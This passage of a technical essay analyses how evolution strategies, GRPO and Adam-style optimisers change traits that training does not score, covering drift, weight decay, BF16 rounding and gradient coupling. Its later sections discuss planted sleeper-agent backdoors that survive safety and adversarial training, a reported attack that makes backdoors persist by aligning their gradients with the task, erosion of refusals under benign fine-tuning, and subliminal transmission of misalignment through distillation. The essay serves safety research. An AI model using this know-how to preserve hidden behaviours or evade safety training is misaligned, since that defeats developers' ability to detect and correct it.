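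The formula also shows what happens to a parameter that has no effect on the reward. For a single parameter h, the average (1/N) · Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ is roughly the correlation, across the 30 copies, between the reward and the random change in h. The true correlation is zero, but in a sample of 30 a chance correlation of about 1/√30, or 0.18, in either direction is typical. ES moves h by α times that chance correlation. This is the same chance covariance that makes unscored traits hitchhike in a finite population. Each step draws a new set of copies, so the steps are independent and their variances add up:

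variance of h after t steps = α²t/N

Squared distances add up across parameters. With d parameters that all behave like h, the expected squared distance from the starting point after T steps is

α²Td/N

Dailey and colleagues calculate how much of one step is useful movement along the gradient and how much is useless movement perpendicular to it. The average movement along the gradient is at most α, while the perpendicular movement is about α√(d/N), where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the perpendicular movement is about 15,000 times as large as the movement along the gradient.

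### ES against GRPO

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, derived this random-walk law and tested it by training the same language model with ES and with GRPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a gradient-based reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same prompt and adjusts the parameters to make the better-than-average answers more likely. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, on four tasks with 200 training examples each: Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), mathematics problems, chemistry questions and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

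The two methods reached similar accuracy when training on one task at a time. After 100 steps, ES scored 75.1% on Countdown against 74.5% for GRPO, 72.4% against 68.8% on mathematics, 68.1% against 74.9% on chemistry, and 87.2% against 86.6% on BoolQ. ES needed about 3.7 times as much computation. With 300 steps, it beat GRPO on all four tasks, at about 11 times the computation.

Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks in sequence and measured how far its parameters had moved from their original values. The ES settings were α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 steps per task. For the first task, the law gives a squared distance of 0.00075² × 100 × 4.02 billion / 30, or about 7,540, which is a distance of 86.8.

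| After training on | ES, predicted | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The prediction uses no information about the tasks and no parameters fitted to the data. In a separate run of 500 steps, the squared distance grew almost perfectly linearly, at a rate 3.6% below the prediction for Qwen and 2.4% above it for a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters.

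ES also changed far more of the parameters than GRPO did. GRPO left about 88% of them within 0.00001 of their original values, compared with 2 to 4% for ES. The two methods' changes were nearly perpendicular. Yet when Hoy and colleagues blended the parameters of the two trained models in various proportions, the blends performed about as well as the models themselves. It seems the two methods found similar solutions to the tasks, and ES also moved the parameters a long way in directions that hardly affect task performance.

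Their theory explains this with an idealised loss that curves along a small number of directions and is flat along all the rest. Suppose the curvature in some direction is λ. Each ES step multiplies the distance from the optimum by

γ = 1 − ασλ/σ_R

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards, and then adds noise with variance α²/N. In a curved direction γ is less than 1 (and above −1 unless the curvature is extreme), so every step undoes part of the earlier wandering. The variance settles at α²/(N(1 − γ²)). In a flat direction λ = 0 and γ = 1, so nothing undoes the wandering and the variance is α²t/N for as long as training lasts. Gradient descent without noise also shrinks the distance along curved directions, but in a flat direction it never moves at all.

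Hoy and colleagues treat GRPO as noiseless gradient descent. Real GRPO has sampling noise, and its optimiser often includes weight decay, so the theorem does not guarantee that it stays put. Some of the measured gap also comes from the settings, so the 87-fold ratio may not hold under others. ES typically moves each parameter by α/√N, about 0.00014, per step. The GRPO runs used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001, which rarely moves a parameter by much more than that rate per step. GRPO's movement levelled off after about 50 steps, but its learning rate was falling throughout the run, which would slow any method down.

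The close fit also doesn't prove that almost every direction is flat. Dailey and colleagues show that using z-scores fixes the length of an ES step at roughly α√(d/N), whatever the rewards are. The straight-line growth therefore tests only whether later steps undo earlier ones, and a gentle curvature might take thousands of steps to show up. Their results suggest that the loss does curve slightly in many directions, because random copies reliably score worse than the original. Much of the wandering is therefore not strictly invisible to the loss, although over a few hundred steps it behaves almost as if it were.

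### What happened to unscored abilities

The sequential runs contain several traits that the evaluator did not score. For example, once training moved on from Countdown, nothing rewarded the model for being good at it. Under ES, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after training on that task to 64.9% at the end of the sequence, averaged over three random seeds. Under GRPO, it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. The final ES figure has a standard deviation of 8.8 points across seeds, so individual runs lost very different amounts. In a single run of each method on the Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

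Hoy and colleagues also gave the models two tests that were not used in training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ES lost 3.7 percentage points over the four tasks and GRPO gained 0.8. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The MMLU result deserves more weight because MMLU has 14,042 questions and a sampling error of roughly a third of a point, while IFEval has 541 prompts and a sampling error of about 1.7 points.

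Unscored abilities sometimes improved under ES. Chemistry accuracy rose from 63.8% to 69.5% before any chemistry training, mostly while the model was learning mathematics. Random wandering is unlikely to produce a gain of that size, so some of what the model learned on the earlier tasks presumably helped with chemistry.

A broader measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if a model's output probabilities are unchanged and grows as they shift. For each method, Hoy and colleagues divided the average shift on the three tasks not being trained by the shift on the task being trained. The ratio was more than twice as high for ES (0.533 ± 0.407) as for GRPO (0.228 ± 0.108), but with three seeds per method the difference is only about 1.25 times its standard error. One GRPO run also went against the trend. In that run, training on chemistry shifted the BoolQ outputs by 4.4 units, compared with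 a median of 0.04 across seeds.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found a clearer pattern within a single task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. ES came close to its best Countdown score after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to roughly 10% below its best. Under GRPO it stayed stable. The continued decline fits a random walk better than a trade-off between the two skills, which would have ended once Countdown stopped improving. The parameters also kept moving under ES, ending about 1,000 times as far from the original as GRPO's. Abdi and colleagues tracked forgetting on only one test, and they point out that a population larger than 30 would reduce the variance. GRPO often includes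 a penalty for straying from the original model, but Hoy and colleagues switched it off, so it can't explain GRPO's stability in their runs.

Qiu and colleagues had reported the opposite. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give concise answers, using a reward that depended only on answer length. At nearly the same reward (0.919 for ES and 0.911 for GRPO), the KL divergence from the original model was 0.813 for ES and 1.591 for GRPO. A smaller step size lowered the ES divergence to 0.274, at a reward of 0.889. But they measured divergence only on test prompts for the trained task. Hoy and colleagues also found a smaller shift on Countdown for ES (0.21) than for GRPO (0.38) after training on that task. The disadvantage of ES appeared mainly on other tasks, which Qiu and colleagues did not measure.

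The experiment by Qiu and colleagues did include one important unscored trait, whether the short answers made sense, and GRPO, the gradient method, harmed it more than ES did. When the penalty for straying from the starting model was weak or absent, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earned a high reward. ES had no such penalty and never did this in their runs. Qiu and colleagues think this is mainly because ES rewards many nearby models together, so a trick that stops working after a small random change gains little. They also say that the mechanisms behind the differences between the two methods still need to be characterised.

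### From moved parameters to changed traits

To a first approximation, a trait changes by the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters, so only movement along the trait's own direction affects it. The total distance moved, 87 for ES and 1 for GRPO, is therefore misleading for any particular trait. ES spreads its movement almost evenly over 4 billion directions, so after 100 steps it has typically moved 0.0014 along any one of them. If only 1% of GRPO's movement lay along the same direction, GRPO would have moved 0.01, about seven times as far. Hoy and colleagues found something similar when they moved the fully trained models further along each method's direction. MMLU and IFEval scores fell faster with distance along GRPO's direction than along ES's.

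The approximation fails for a trait that is already near a peak, as a well-trained ability is likely to be. Moving away from a peak lowers the trait whichever way one goes. The loss along each direction is tiny, but there are billions of directions, and the losses add up instead of cancelling. If Q is the matrix that describes how the ability curves downwards around its peak, and tr(Q) is the sum of its curvatures over all directions, the average fall after T steps is

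½ · (α²T/N) · tr(Q)

Dailey and colleagues use the same formula, with σ² in place of α²T/N, to explain why random copies score worse than the original. With α²T/N, the formula gives a drop in score that is proportional to the number of steps and occurs in every run. MMLU accuracy under ES roughly followed this pattern, falling from 77.5% to 77.0%, 76.2%, 74.6% and 73.8% over the four tasks.

So ES can change unscored traits in different ways even if none of them affects the reward. An ability near its peak should erode steadily. A leaning that could as easily go up as down, such as z in the toy model with k = 0, should drift randomly around its starting value. With the settings in these experiments it would hardly move, and after 100 steps z would still average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. The forgetting results support the prediction about abilities, but the prediction about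 leanings is only a calculation so far, because Hoy, Abdi and their colleagues measured accuracy and shifts in output and did not track a disposition such as agreeing with the user.

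## What happens to parameters that receive no loss gradient

A parameter with no loss gradient can still change, because optimisers used in practice do more than subtract the gradient. They carry over part of the previous step, rescale each parameter's gradient and often shrink every weight.

### The update rule, term by term

In the toy model with k = 0, the parameter h alone sets the unscored trait, and h's slope g is zero on every training example. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore leaves h at 0.5.

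Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, m ← βm + g, and subtracts ηm instead. The constant β is usually 0.9. If h has never had a gradient, m is zero and h doesn't change. If h had a gradient that then stopped, as could happen if a developer switched datasets in the middle of a run, m shrinks by 10% per step and h keeps moving. If the gradient had been constant for a long time, the remaining movement adds up to nine more steps of the size h was taking before the gradient stopped.

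Most language models train with some version of Adam. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, give the step as

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Two constants, β₁ and β₂, set how slowly older gradients lose weight in these averages. With no gradient, m̂ is zero, so h again does not change.

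If the developer adds an L2 penalty, ½λθ², to the loss to discourage large weights, h's only gradient is the penalty's, λh. Adam's m̂ then starts at λh and √v̂ at λ|h|. Adam divides m̂ by √v̂, so λ cancels and h at first moves towards zero by about η per step, however weak the penalty is (as long as λ|h| is well above ε). With Adam's default constants and η = 10⁻⁵, a weight of 0.01 shrinks by about 10% in 100 steps and by about three-quarters in 1,000.

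Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, were concerned with the opposite case. Adam divides the penalty by the size of the whole gradient, so weights with large loss gradients shrink less than they should. Their remedy, AdamW, takes the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks the weights separately. In the form that current training code generally uses, the step is

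θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ

For h the middle term is zero, so each step multiplies h by 1 − ηλ.

| Optimiser | Effect of one step on h when its loss gradient is always zero |
|---|---|
| Plain SGD | none |
| SGD with momentum | none, once any leftover momentum has faded |
| SGD with an L2 penalty | multiplies h by 1 − ηλ |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | moves h towards zero, by about η at first |
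| AdamW | multiplies h by 1 − ηλ |

### How fast weight decay works

After T steps of AdamW at a constant learning rate, the fraction of h that remains is

(1 − ηλ)^T ≈ e^(−ηλT)

*Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of learning-rate schedules, gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay λ for training large language models. Suppose a long pretraining run takes 100,000 steps at a learning rate η of 3×10⁻⁴. Then ηλT = 3, so about 5% of the weight is left and the toy trait falls from 0.5 to 0.025. In a fine-tune of 10,000 steps at η = 10⁻⁵, ηλT is only 0.01, so about 99% of the weight is left and the trait falls from 0.5 to 0.495.

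*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) treats each weight as a moving average of its past updates, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. That is about 33,000 steps in the pretraining example and a million in the fine-tuning example. When a parameter stops getting gradients, the contribution of its earlier updates decays over this timescale.

How much of an unused weight survives decay depends on the settings. The defaults in PyTorch's *AdamW*, a standard implementation, are η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, which would leave 37% after 100,000 steps. Reinforcement learning often uses much smaller learning rates. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, mostly trained for 150 steps with η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01, and decay over that run removes less than two millionths of a weight. If the learning rate falls linearly from 3×10⁻⁴ to zero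 over the 100,000 pretraining steps, as *Straight to Zero* recommends, the exponent halves and 22% survives instead of 5%. The result also depends on how the code defines λ. Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula does not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so the same λ shrinks weights far faster.

Weights that the loss does use can resist weight decay. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) tracked the overall size of the weights in Pythia-70M, a small language model. While the weights were growing, the learning signal accounted for 88 to 94% of the forces on their size, and decay dominated only late in the run.

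Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which doesn't necessarily improve behaviour. If an unused weight holds a safeguard for situations that never come up in training, decay erases the safeguard as fast as it would erase a flaw.

The best-known case of weight decay removing a whole mechanism comes from grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained such a network on addition modulo 113 and analysed its circuitry. The memorising circuitry disappeared last, after the general rule had made it unnecessary. But their learning rate was 0.001 and λ was 1, so weight decay acted over a timescale of 1,000 steps, about 33 times shorter than in the pretraining example. Weight decay has no comparable effect in fine-tuning at ordinary settings.

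### Zero on every example, or only on average

All of this assumes that h has a slope of zero on every training example. A slope that is zero only on average behaves differently. Suppose half the examples push h up with strength a and the other half push it down equally hard. The average loss is flat along h, so the trait counts as loss-invisible. But a random batch of B examples rarely contains equal numbers of each kind, so its gradient for h has a standard deviation of a/√B. After T steps of plain SGD, h has typically moved

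ηa√(T/B)

from its starting value. With a = 1, B = 100, η = 0.001 and T = 10,000, that is 0.01. (If every example appears exactly once per pass through the data, the pushes in this simple case cancel by the end of each pass. Reinforcement learning generates new examples as it goes, so it has no such guarantee.)

Under Adam, the drift in h does not depend on a or B, because dividing by √v̂ rescales the noise to a standard size. The typical drift is about η√T, or 0.001 in the fine-tuning example. Weight decay over the same run reduces a weight of 0.01 by only 0.0001, so batch noise moves the weight about ten times as far as decay does.

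Over the pretraining run, decay and noise come into balance. At a constant learning rate, h ends up scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about √(η/2λ), or 0.039. Noise replaces nearly all of the original value, so a trait that depends on h ends up random rather than absent. Like evolution strategies, gradient training can therefore make a parameter drift, but only if training examples push on it.

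### How Adam enlarges small gradients

Few parameters in a large network have a gradient of exactly zero, and under Adam a parameter with a tiny gradient can move much further than one with none. As Kingma and Ba point out, multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves Adam's step unchanged, because the constant cancels in the ratio m̂/√v̂. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ therefore moves a parameter by about η per step, just as a gradient of 1 would. Over 10,000 steps at η = 10⁻⁵, plain SGD would move the parameter by 10⁻⁷ and Adam by about 0.1, which is ten times the size of a typical weight.

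The step shrinks substantially only when the gradient gets close to ε. At a gradient of 10⁻⁸, the step is half its usual size. For a gradient of 10⁻¹² and a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calculates a step of about 3×10⁻¹⁰, which is negligible for almost any purpose.

Noise also slows the consistent movement of parameters under Adam. If a gradient's average is only 1% of its standard deviation across batches, then after T steps at learning rate η the parameter has moved about 0.01ηT in a consistent direction and about η√T at random. The consistent movement becomes larger than the random movement only after about 10,000 steps, so in a much shorter run the effect of a weak gradient looks like drift.

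When a parameter behind a dormant behaviour receives a rare gradient, Adam can make a disproportionately large update. Suppose the parameter has had no gradient for many thousands of steps, and then one stray example activates it. Its v̂, the running average of its squared gradients, is near zero, so Adam divides by a very small number. Kingma and Ba's bound on the resulting step is η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), where η is the learning rate. With their default constants, the step is about 3.2η however faint the gradient was, provided it is well above ε. Momentum then carries the parameter further, to a total of about 32η, or about 6η if β₂ is 0.95 instead of 0.999, as many language-model developers set it. Either distance is small at fine-tuning learning rates, but a few hundred stray examples that push the same way could matter.

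The effect is stronger when large gradients persist after a long run of near-zero ones. Miahi and Belilovsky calculated Adam's step size for 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large, constant ones. The step grew to 6.57η after 12 large gradients, then fell back towards η. They consider this sequence unrealistic for ordinary parameters in reinforcement learning, nearly all of which have some gradient at every step. It may be fairly realistic for a dormant circuit that suddenly comes into use.

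### When a smaller weight leaves the behaviour intact

Even when decay shrinks a weight, the behaviour may not weaken. Modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a list of numbers to a standard size. If a layer outputs 3 and 4, normalising to length 1 gives 0.6 and 0.8. If decay halves every weight in that layer, the outputs become 1.5 and 2, which normalise to the same values. This is common enough that *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) discusses a variant of AdamW that treats every linear layer except the output layer as normalised.

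Normalisation cancels the shrinkage of a dormant component only if everything else that enters the normalisation shrinks with it. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, many components add their outputs to one shared list of numbers before a normalisation layer rescales it. If the loss keeps the other components at full size, the dormant component contributes a shrinking share of the sum, and rescaling does not restore that share.

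Decay can also be hard to see in the model's final choice of output. Suppose a dormant mechanism gives a harmful answer a lead of 6 in log-odds over a harmless one, so that the model picks the harmful answer 99.8% of the time when the cue appears. If decay halves the lead, the model still picks it 95% of the time, and if the lead falls to 5% of its original size, 57% of the time. But if the mechanism runs through two decaying layers in a row with no normalisation between them, the lead shrinks by the product of the two factors, and at 5% each almost none of it remains. The percentage of weight that survives can therefore understate or overstate the percentage of behaviour that survives.

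### Why most weights look untouched after reinforcement learning

If most parameters had no gradient during fine-tuning, dormant traits could remain undisturbed in much of the model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports findings that seem to suggest this. In the published models it compared, between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning, counting differences of up to 10⁻⁵ as no change. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15% unchanged. In one closely tracked run, 72% of the parameters never changed, 8% changed and then changed back, and 20% consistently changed.

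They also repeated two training runs, freezing the parameters that had not changed the first time. The partly frozen models did as well as the originals or better (72.2% against 69.8% on a mathematics test in one case), and no parameter differed by more than 10⁻⁴ between the two versions. So the unchanged parameters contributed little to learning the task.

A parameter can stay unchanged even when its gradient is not zero. Miahi and Belilovsky measured gradients in five models during GRPO training and found that about 99% were non-zero at each step, but rounding left about 99% of the weights unchanged from one step to the next. Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart, so a change smaller than about |w|/256 is rounded away. For a weight of 0.01, this threshold is about 4×10⁻⁵. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, a typical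 Adam step is about 13 times smaller than that.

Rounding also fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that normalisation layers hardly changed. Weights in these layers are often much larger than the rest, and a weight of 1 would change only after about 1,300 consistent steps at that learning rate.

Mukherjee and colleagues think instead that updates are sparse mainly because reinforcement learning trains a model on answers close to those it already gives. About 91% of the parameters stayed the same when supervised fine-tuning used the model's own filtered answers, but only about 7% did when a preference-training method used unfamiliar data. Many of these comparisons rely on published models, so other settings, such as the learning rate, may also have differed. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) takes a middle position, that reinforcement learning does tend to change some weights rather than others,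 but limited precision makes the updates look sparser than they are. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) supports at least the part about precision. Across five training set-ups, sparsity was weak in a 32-bit format and strongest in an 8-bit one. A count of unchanged weights is therefore weak evidence that a trait's parameters had no gradient. Rounding may also partly explain why Hoy and colleagues found so little change under GRPO, since a single full-sized step at their initial learning rate would move a weight only as far as their 10⁻⁵ cut-off.

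Whether rounded-off updates are lost depends on how the program stores the weights. Mixed-precision training keeps a 32-bit master copy, where small updates add up until they are large enough to change the rounded weight. Pure BF16 training has no such copy, so the updates are lost. The same applies to weight decay. In the pretraining example, decay removes 0.003% of a weight per step, far below the rounding threshold of about 0.4%. With ordinary rounding and no master copy, an unused weight would never decay, so the 5% figure holds only for training that keeps weights in higher precision.

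Changes too small to appear in BF16 can still have a large combined effect. In one experiment by Gao and Gao, a single optimiser step raised a model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84% when the model ran in full 32-bit precision. The copy rounded to BF16 stayed at 19% over three steps. They also found that the 32-bit master copy can score 12 to 50 points below the rounded copy that generated answers during training. A developer who tests one copy for a hidden flaw and deploys the other may be deploying a model that behaves quite differently from the one tested.

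### Dormant behaviours under further training

A dormant behaviour that has its own parameters and never appears in the fine-tuning data should survive, because a fine-tune of ordinary length removes about 1% of its weights. The best-known test is a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. They trained models to write secure code unless the prompt contained a particular cue, in which case the models wrote exploitable code. With the cue, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. They then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train against it. None reliably removed the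 flaw.

Weak gradients and slow decay are enough to explain why the backdoor survived the first two methods. Its survival under adversarial training needs another explanation, because that method searches for prompts that activate the backdoor. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their cues more precisely, which made them look safe when they were not. Plausibly, the gradient reached the part of the network that recognises the cue, and responding to fewer false cues lowered the loss enough that little gradient was left to change the part that writes the bad code.

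Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted these behaviours, so their results do not measure how often such behaviours arise on their own. A flaw that develops in ordinary training might share more of its parameters with useful skills, and clean training could then affect it more.

Later work shows that persistence is only one possible outcome. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) planted various hidden behaviours in models that use software tools, then fine-tuned the models. It reports four outcomes: erasure, partial survival, persistence and rerouting. It also cites two 2024 studies in which planted behaviours survived later training. In one, that training used trustworthy records of agents at work, and in the other, it followed direct edits to a model's weights.

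Weight decay is far too slow to erase a behaviour in a typical fine-tune, so when a behaviour is erased, the training gradient (or the noise in it) has probably reached the parameters behind it, which were still in use even though the behaviour was absent from the outputs. The same paper describes a 2026 attack that makes a hidden behaviour last through several rounds of fine-tuning by aligning its gradients with those of the ordinary task. The attack would be unnecessary if clean training never changed the parameters involved. Both findings suggest that dormant behaviours have no single persistence rate, because survival depends on how much of the underlying mechanism the new training data uses.

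### Checking the gradients directly

A practitioner can check how training affects the parameters behind a known trait. They first find inputs that bring the trait out, measure the trait as a number, and compute the gradient of that number with respect to the parameters. The trait depends most on the parameters with the largest entries. They then compute the loss gradient for those parameters on several thousand training examples, one example at a time. If every value is zero, only weight decay and leftover momentum can move the parameters. If the values vary but average to zero, the parameters will wander. If the average differs from zero, training pushes them in a consistent direction. The batch average alone would not distinguish the first two cases.

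The check is less sensitive than it looks. With 10,000 examples, the average is uncertain by 1% of the spread between examples, so a push of 2% of the spread is barely detectable. In a batch of 100 examples, the noise in the average is 10% of the spread, so the same push is 20% of the noise. Adam would turn that into a steady movement of about 0.2η per step. Over 10,000 steps at η = 10⁻⁵, the parameter would move by 0.02, twice the size of a typical weight.

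The raw gradient can even give the wrong sign for a trait's change under Adam. Suppose a trait rises by 1 per unit of one parameter and by 2 per unit of another, and the loss gradients of the two are 1 and −0.1. Plain SGD changes the trait by −η(1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.1)) = −0.8η. Adam moves both parameters by about the same amount, so the first falls by about η, the second rises by about η, and the trait rises by about η. It is therefore safer to record the optimiser's actual updates and compare those with the trait's gradient.

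A finding that a trait's parameters receive no gradient also may not hold for long. A part of the network that is inactive on the current examples can become active when the data changes or earlier layers shift, and its gradients then stop being zero. The trait can change even while its own parameters stay fixed, because they act on signals that other parameters produce. If training makes such a signal 20% stronger, a frozen weight that multiplies it has a 20% larger effect. A developer who has never triggered a dormant behaviour also cannot compute its gradient. For a known trait, the most reliable supplement to checking gradients is to trigger it deliberately at several points during training, using the copy of the model that users will get.

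## How shared parameters move a trait the evaluator does not score

A trait often depends on parameters that the scored task also uses. When training changes those parameters, it changes the trait too, even if the parameters that affect only the trait get no gradient and don't change.

### Gradient coupling

A small change Δθ in the parameters changes a trait z by about the inner product of Δθ with the trait's gradient, ∇z:

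Δz ≈ Σᵢ (∂z/∂θᵢ) · Δθᵢ

Plain gradient descent moves each parameter by −η · ∂L/∂θᵢ. Substituting that gives

Δz ≈ −η · Σᵢ (∂z/∂θᵢ)(∂L/∂θᵢ) = −η ∇z·∇L

The gradient coupling is the inner product ∇z·∇L, where z is the trait and L is the loss. A gradient descent step raises the trait if the coupling is negative and lowers it if the coupling is positive. A parameter contributes to the coupling only if it affects both the trait and the loss.

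In the toy model, the scored output is y = u, the trait is z = h + k·u and the loss is ½(u − 1)². The loss has slope u − 1 for u and zero for h, while the trait has slope k for u and 1 for h. The coupling is therefore k(u − 1), and h contributes nothing to it. With k = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises z from 0.5 to 0.6 and the second raises it to 0.69. The steps shrink as u approaches 1, by which time z has changed by k in total. It ends at

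z = 0.5 + k

which is 1.5 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 0 and −0.5 for k = −1. In all three cases h is still 0.5. A developer who inspected only h would wrongly conclude that training had left the trait alone.

Unlike drift, this movement is the same in every run, and weight decay does not undo it. Over the long pretraining run in the earlier example, decay shrinks h, the part of the trait that the loss does not use, from 0.5 to 0.025. The loss keeps u close to 1, so the part that training carried along stays near k, and z ends near 0.025 + k.

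### The counterpart of Lande's G

Suppose a network has several traits and the loss depends on the parameters only through them. Write βⱼ for the rate at which the loss falls as trait j rises. The change in trait i over one step is then

Δzᵢ ≈ η · Σⱼ Kᵢⱼβⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇zᵢ·∇zⱼ

This has the same form as Lande's equation, Δz̄ = Gβ, with the matrix of inner products K in place of G. In the toy model, the entry of K that connects the scored output to the trait is k, so the trait rises by k for every unit that y rises. The same is true under Lande's equation when u and h vary independently in the population.

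The two matrices differ once u and h do not vary independently. If u has variance V in a population, the entries that connect y and z are

G_yz = kV + cov(u, h)

K_yz = k

The term kV comes from pleiotropy, since it exists only if u affects both traits. The covariance term is linkage, which any finite population has by chance. K has no covariance term, because a single network has only one value of u and one value of h.

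G also depends on the amount of variation in the population. With no variation, V and the covariance are both zero and selection changes nothing. K depends on the network's architecture and current weights, so gradient training needs no variation, and the coupling changes only when the weights do. A biologist has to estimate G from many individuals, whereas a developer can compute an entry of K from two gradients of one network.

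Adam's rescaling can reverse the direction in which a coupling moves a trait, as in the earlier example, but it cannot couple traits that share no parameters. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the coupling for a network whose two sets of outputs share hidden layers, and in that network the coupling comes entirely from the shared layers.

Gradient training of a single network therefore has pleiotropy but no linkage. The forum list was correct about genetic hitchhiking in the strict sense, but unscored traits may still change.

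### Weak couplings over many steps

The usual measure of coupling is the cosine between two gradients, which is their inner product divided by both lengths. For two random directions among a billion parameters, the cosine is typically about 0.00003, so one might expect most couplings in a large network to be negligible.

A weak coupling can still matter if its sign is consistent. Suppose the cosine between each training step and the direction that raises a trait is 0.001. After 10,000 equal steps, the network has moved 10 step lengths in that direction. If the cosine had the same size but a random sign at each step, the net movement would typically be only 0.1 step lengths.

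More training steps do not move the trait further once the loss has stopped falling. In the toy model with k = 0.01, z ends at 0.51 however long training lasts, because u stops at 1. The total change in the trait depends on how far the shared parameters move and how steeply the trait responds to them.

### Coupling that appears during training

A coupling can also be absent at first and appear during training. Suppose the toy model's scored output is now y = u·h, the trait is h itself, and training starts again from u = 0 and h = 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to h is (uh − 1)u, which is zero at the start, so a check of the gradients there would find no coupling. The slope with respect to u is −0.5, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves u to 0.05. The slope with respect to h is then about −0.049, and h begins to rise. With very small steps, h ends at about 1.06, more than twice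 its starting value.

This happens because changing u changes the effect of h on the output. Such interactions are common in neural networks, where each layer multiplies the results of the layer before by its own weights. If g is the loss gradient at the start, H is the matrix of second derivatives and t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the parameters move by about

−t·g + ½t²·Hg

If g has no component along the trait's direction, the first term does not affect the trait. But Hg may have one, and then the trait initially changes in proportion to t².

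Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this expansion to explain why fine-tuning a model on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. They assume that the safety behaviour starts at its peak, so the damage grows with the square of the model's movement in the directions that affect that behaviour. If the movement grows as t², where t is training time, the damage grows as t⁴, and doubling a short training run multiplies the damage by 16. If training pushed the model in those directions from the start, the movement would grow in proportion to t, and doubling the run would multiply the damage by only 4.

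Springer and colleagues' theorem requires that the safety behaviour depend mainly on a small number of directions, that the fine-tuning gradient start out nearly perpendicular to these directions, and that the curvature then turn the gradient towards them. The resulting damage, which they call "structurally inevitable", is inevitable only if the curvature condition holds, and they did not measure whether it does.

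They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and tested them on 520 harmful requests. Every dataset made the models more harmful. When they trained all the weights, the datasets that did the most damage generally moved the weights further in safety-sensitive directions, with one exception. The pattern was unclear under low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. This measure uses the total change in the weights at the end of training, so it cannot show whether the coupling was there from the start or appeared later. Calculating the curvature term directly would have taken too much compute.

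Springer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which safety dropped sharply within five gradient steps. A coupling present from the start would explain that drop at least as easily, because the t⁴ term is smallest early on. The mechanism behind the t⁴ term is mathematically sound, but nobody has measured how much it contributes to the erosion of real safety training. It also exposes a weakness in defences that identify the safety-sensitive directions once, before fine-tuning, and then keep the gradient out of them. Those directions can shift as the weights change, so the defence would have to keep recomputing them.

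### Subliminal learning

The most direct test of gradient coupling comes from distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher to love owls and had it produce only lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. They discarded any output that broke a strict format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The student never received the instruction but came to prefer owls much more strongly than the original model did.

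The same thing happened with other animals and with trees. It also happened with misalignment, meaning harmful or hostile behaviour, even after numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were removed. Program code and written-out reasoning also transmitted traits.

#### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the teacher and the student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small gradient step on the teacher's outputs, for any inputs, moves the student towards the teacher. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) restates this as the student's step having a non-negative inner product with the teacher's gradient step, which is zero only in the exceptional case that the two are perpendicular.

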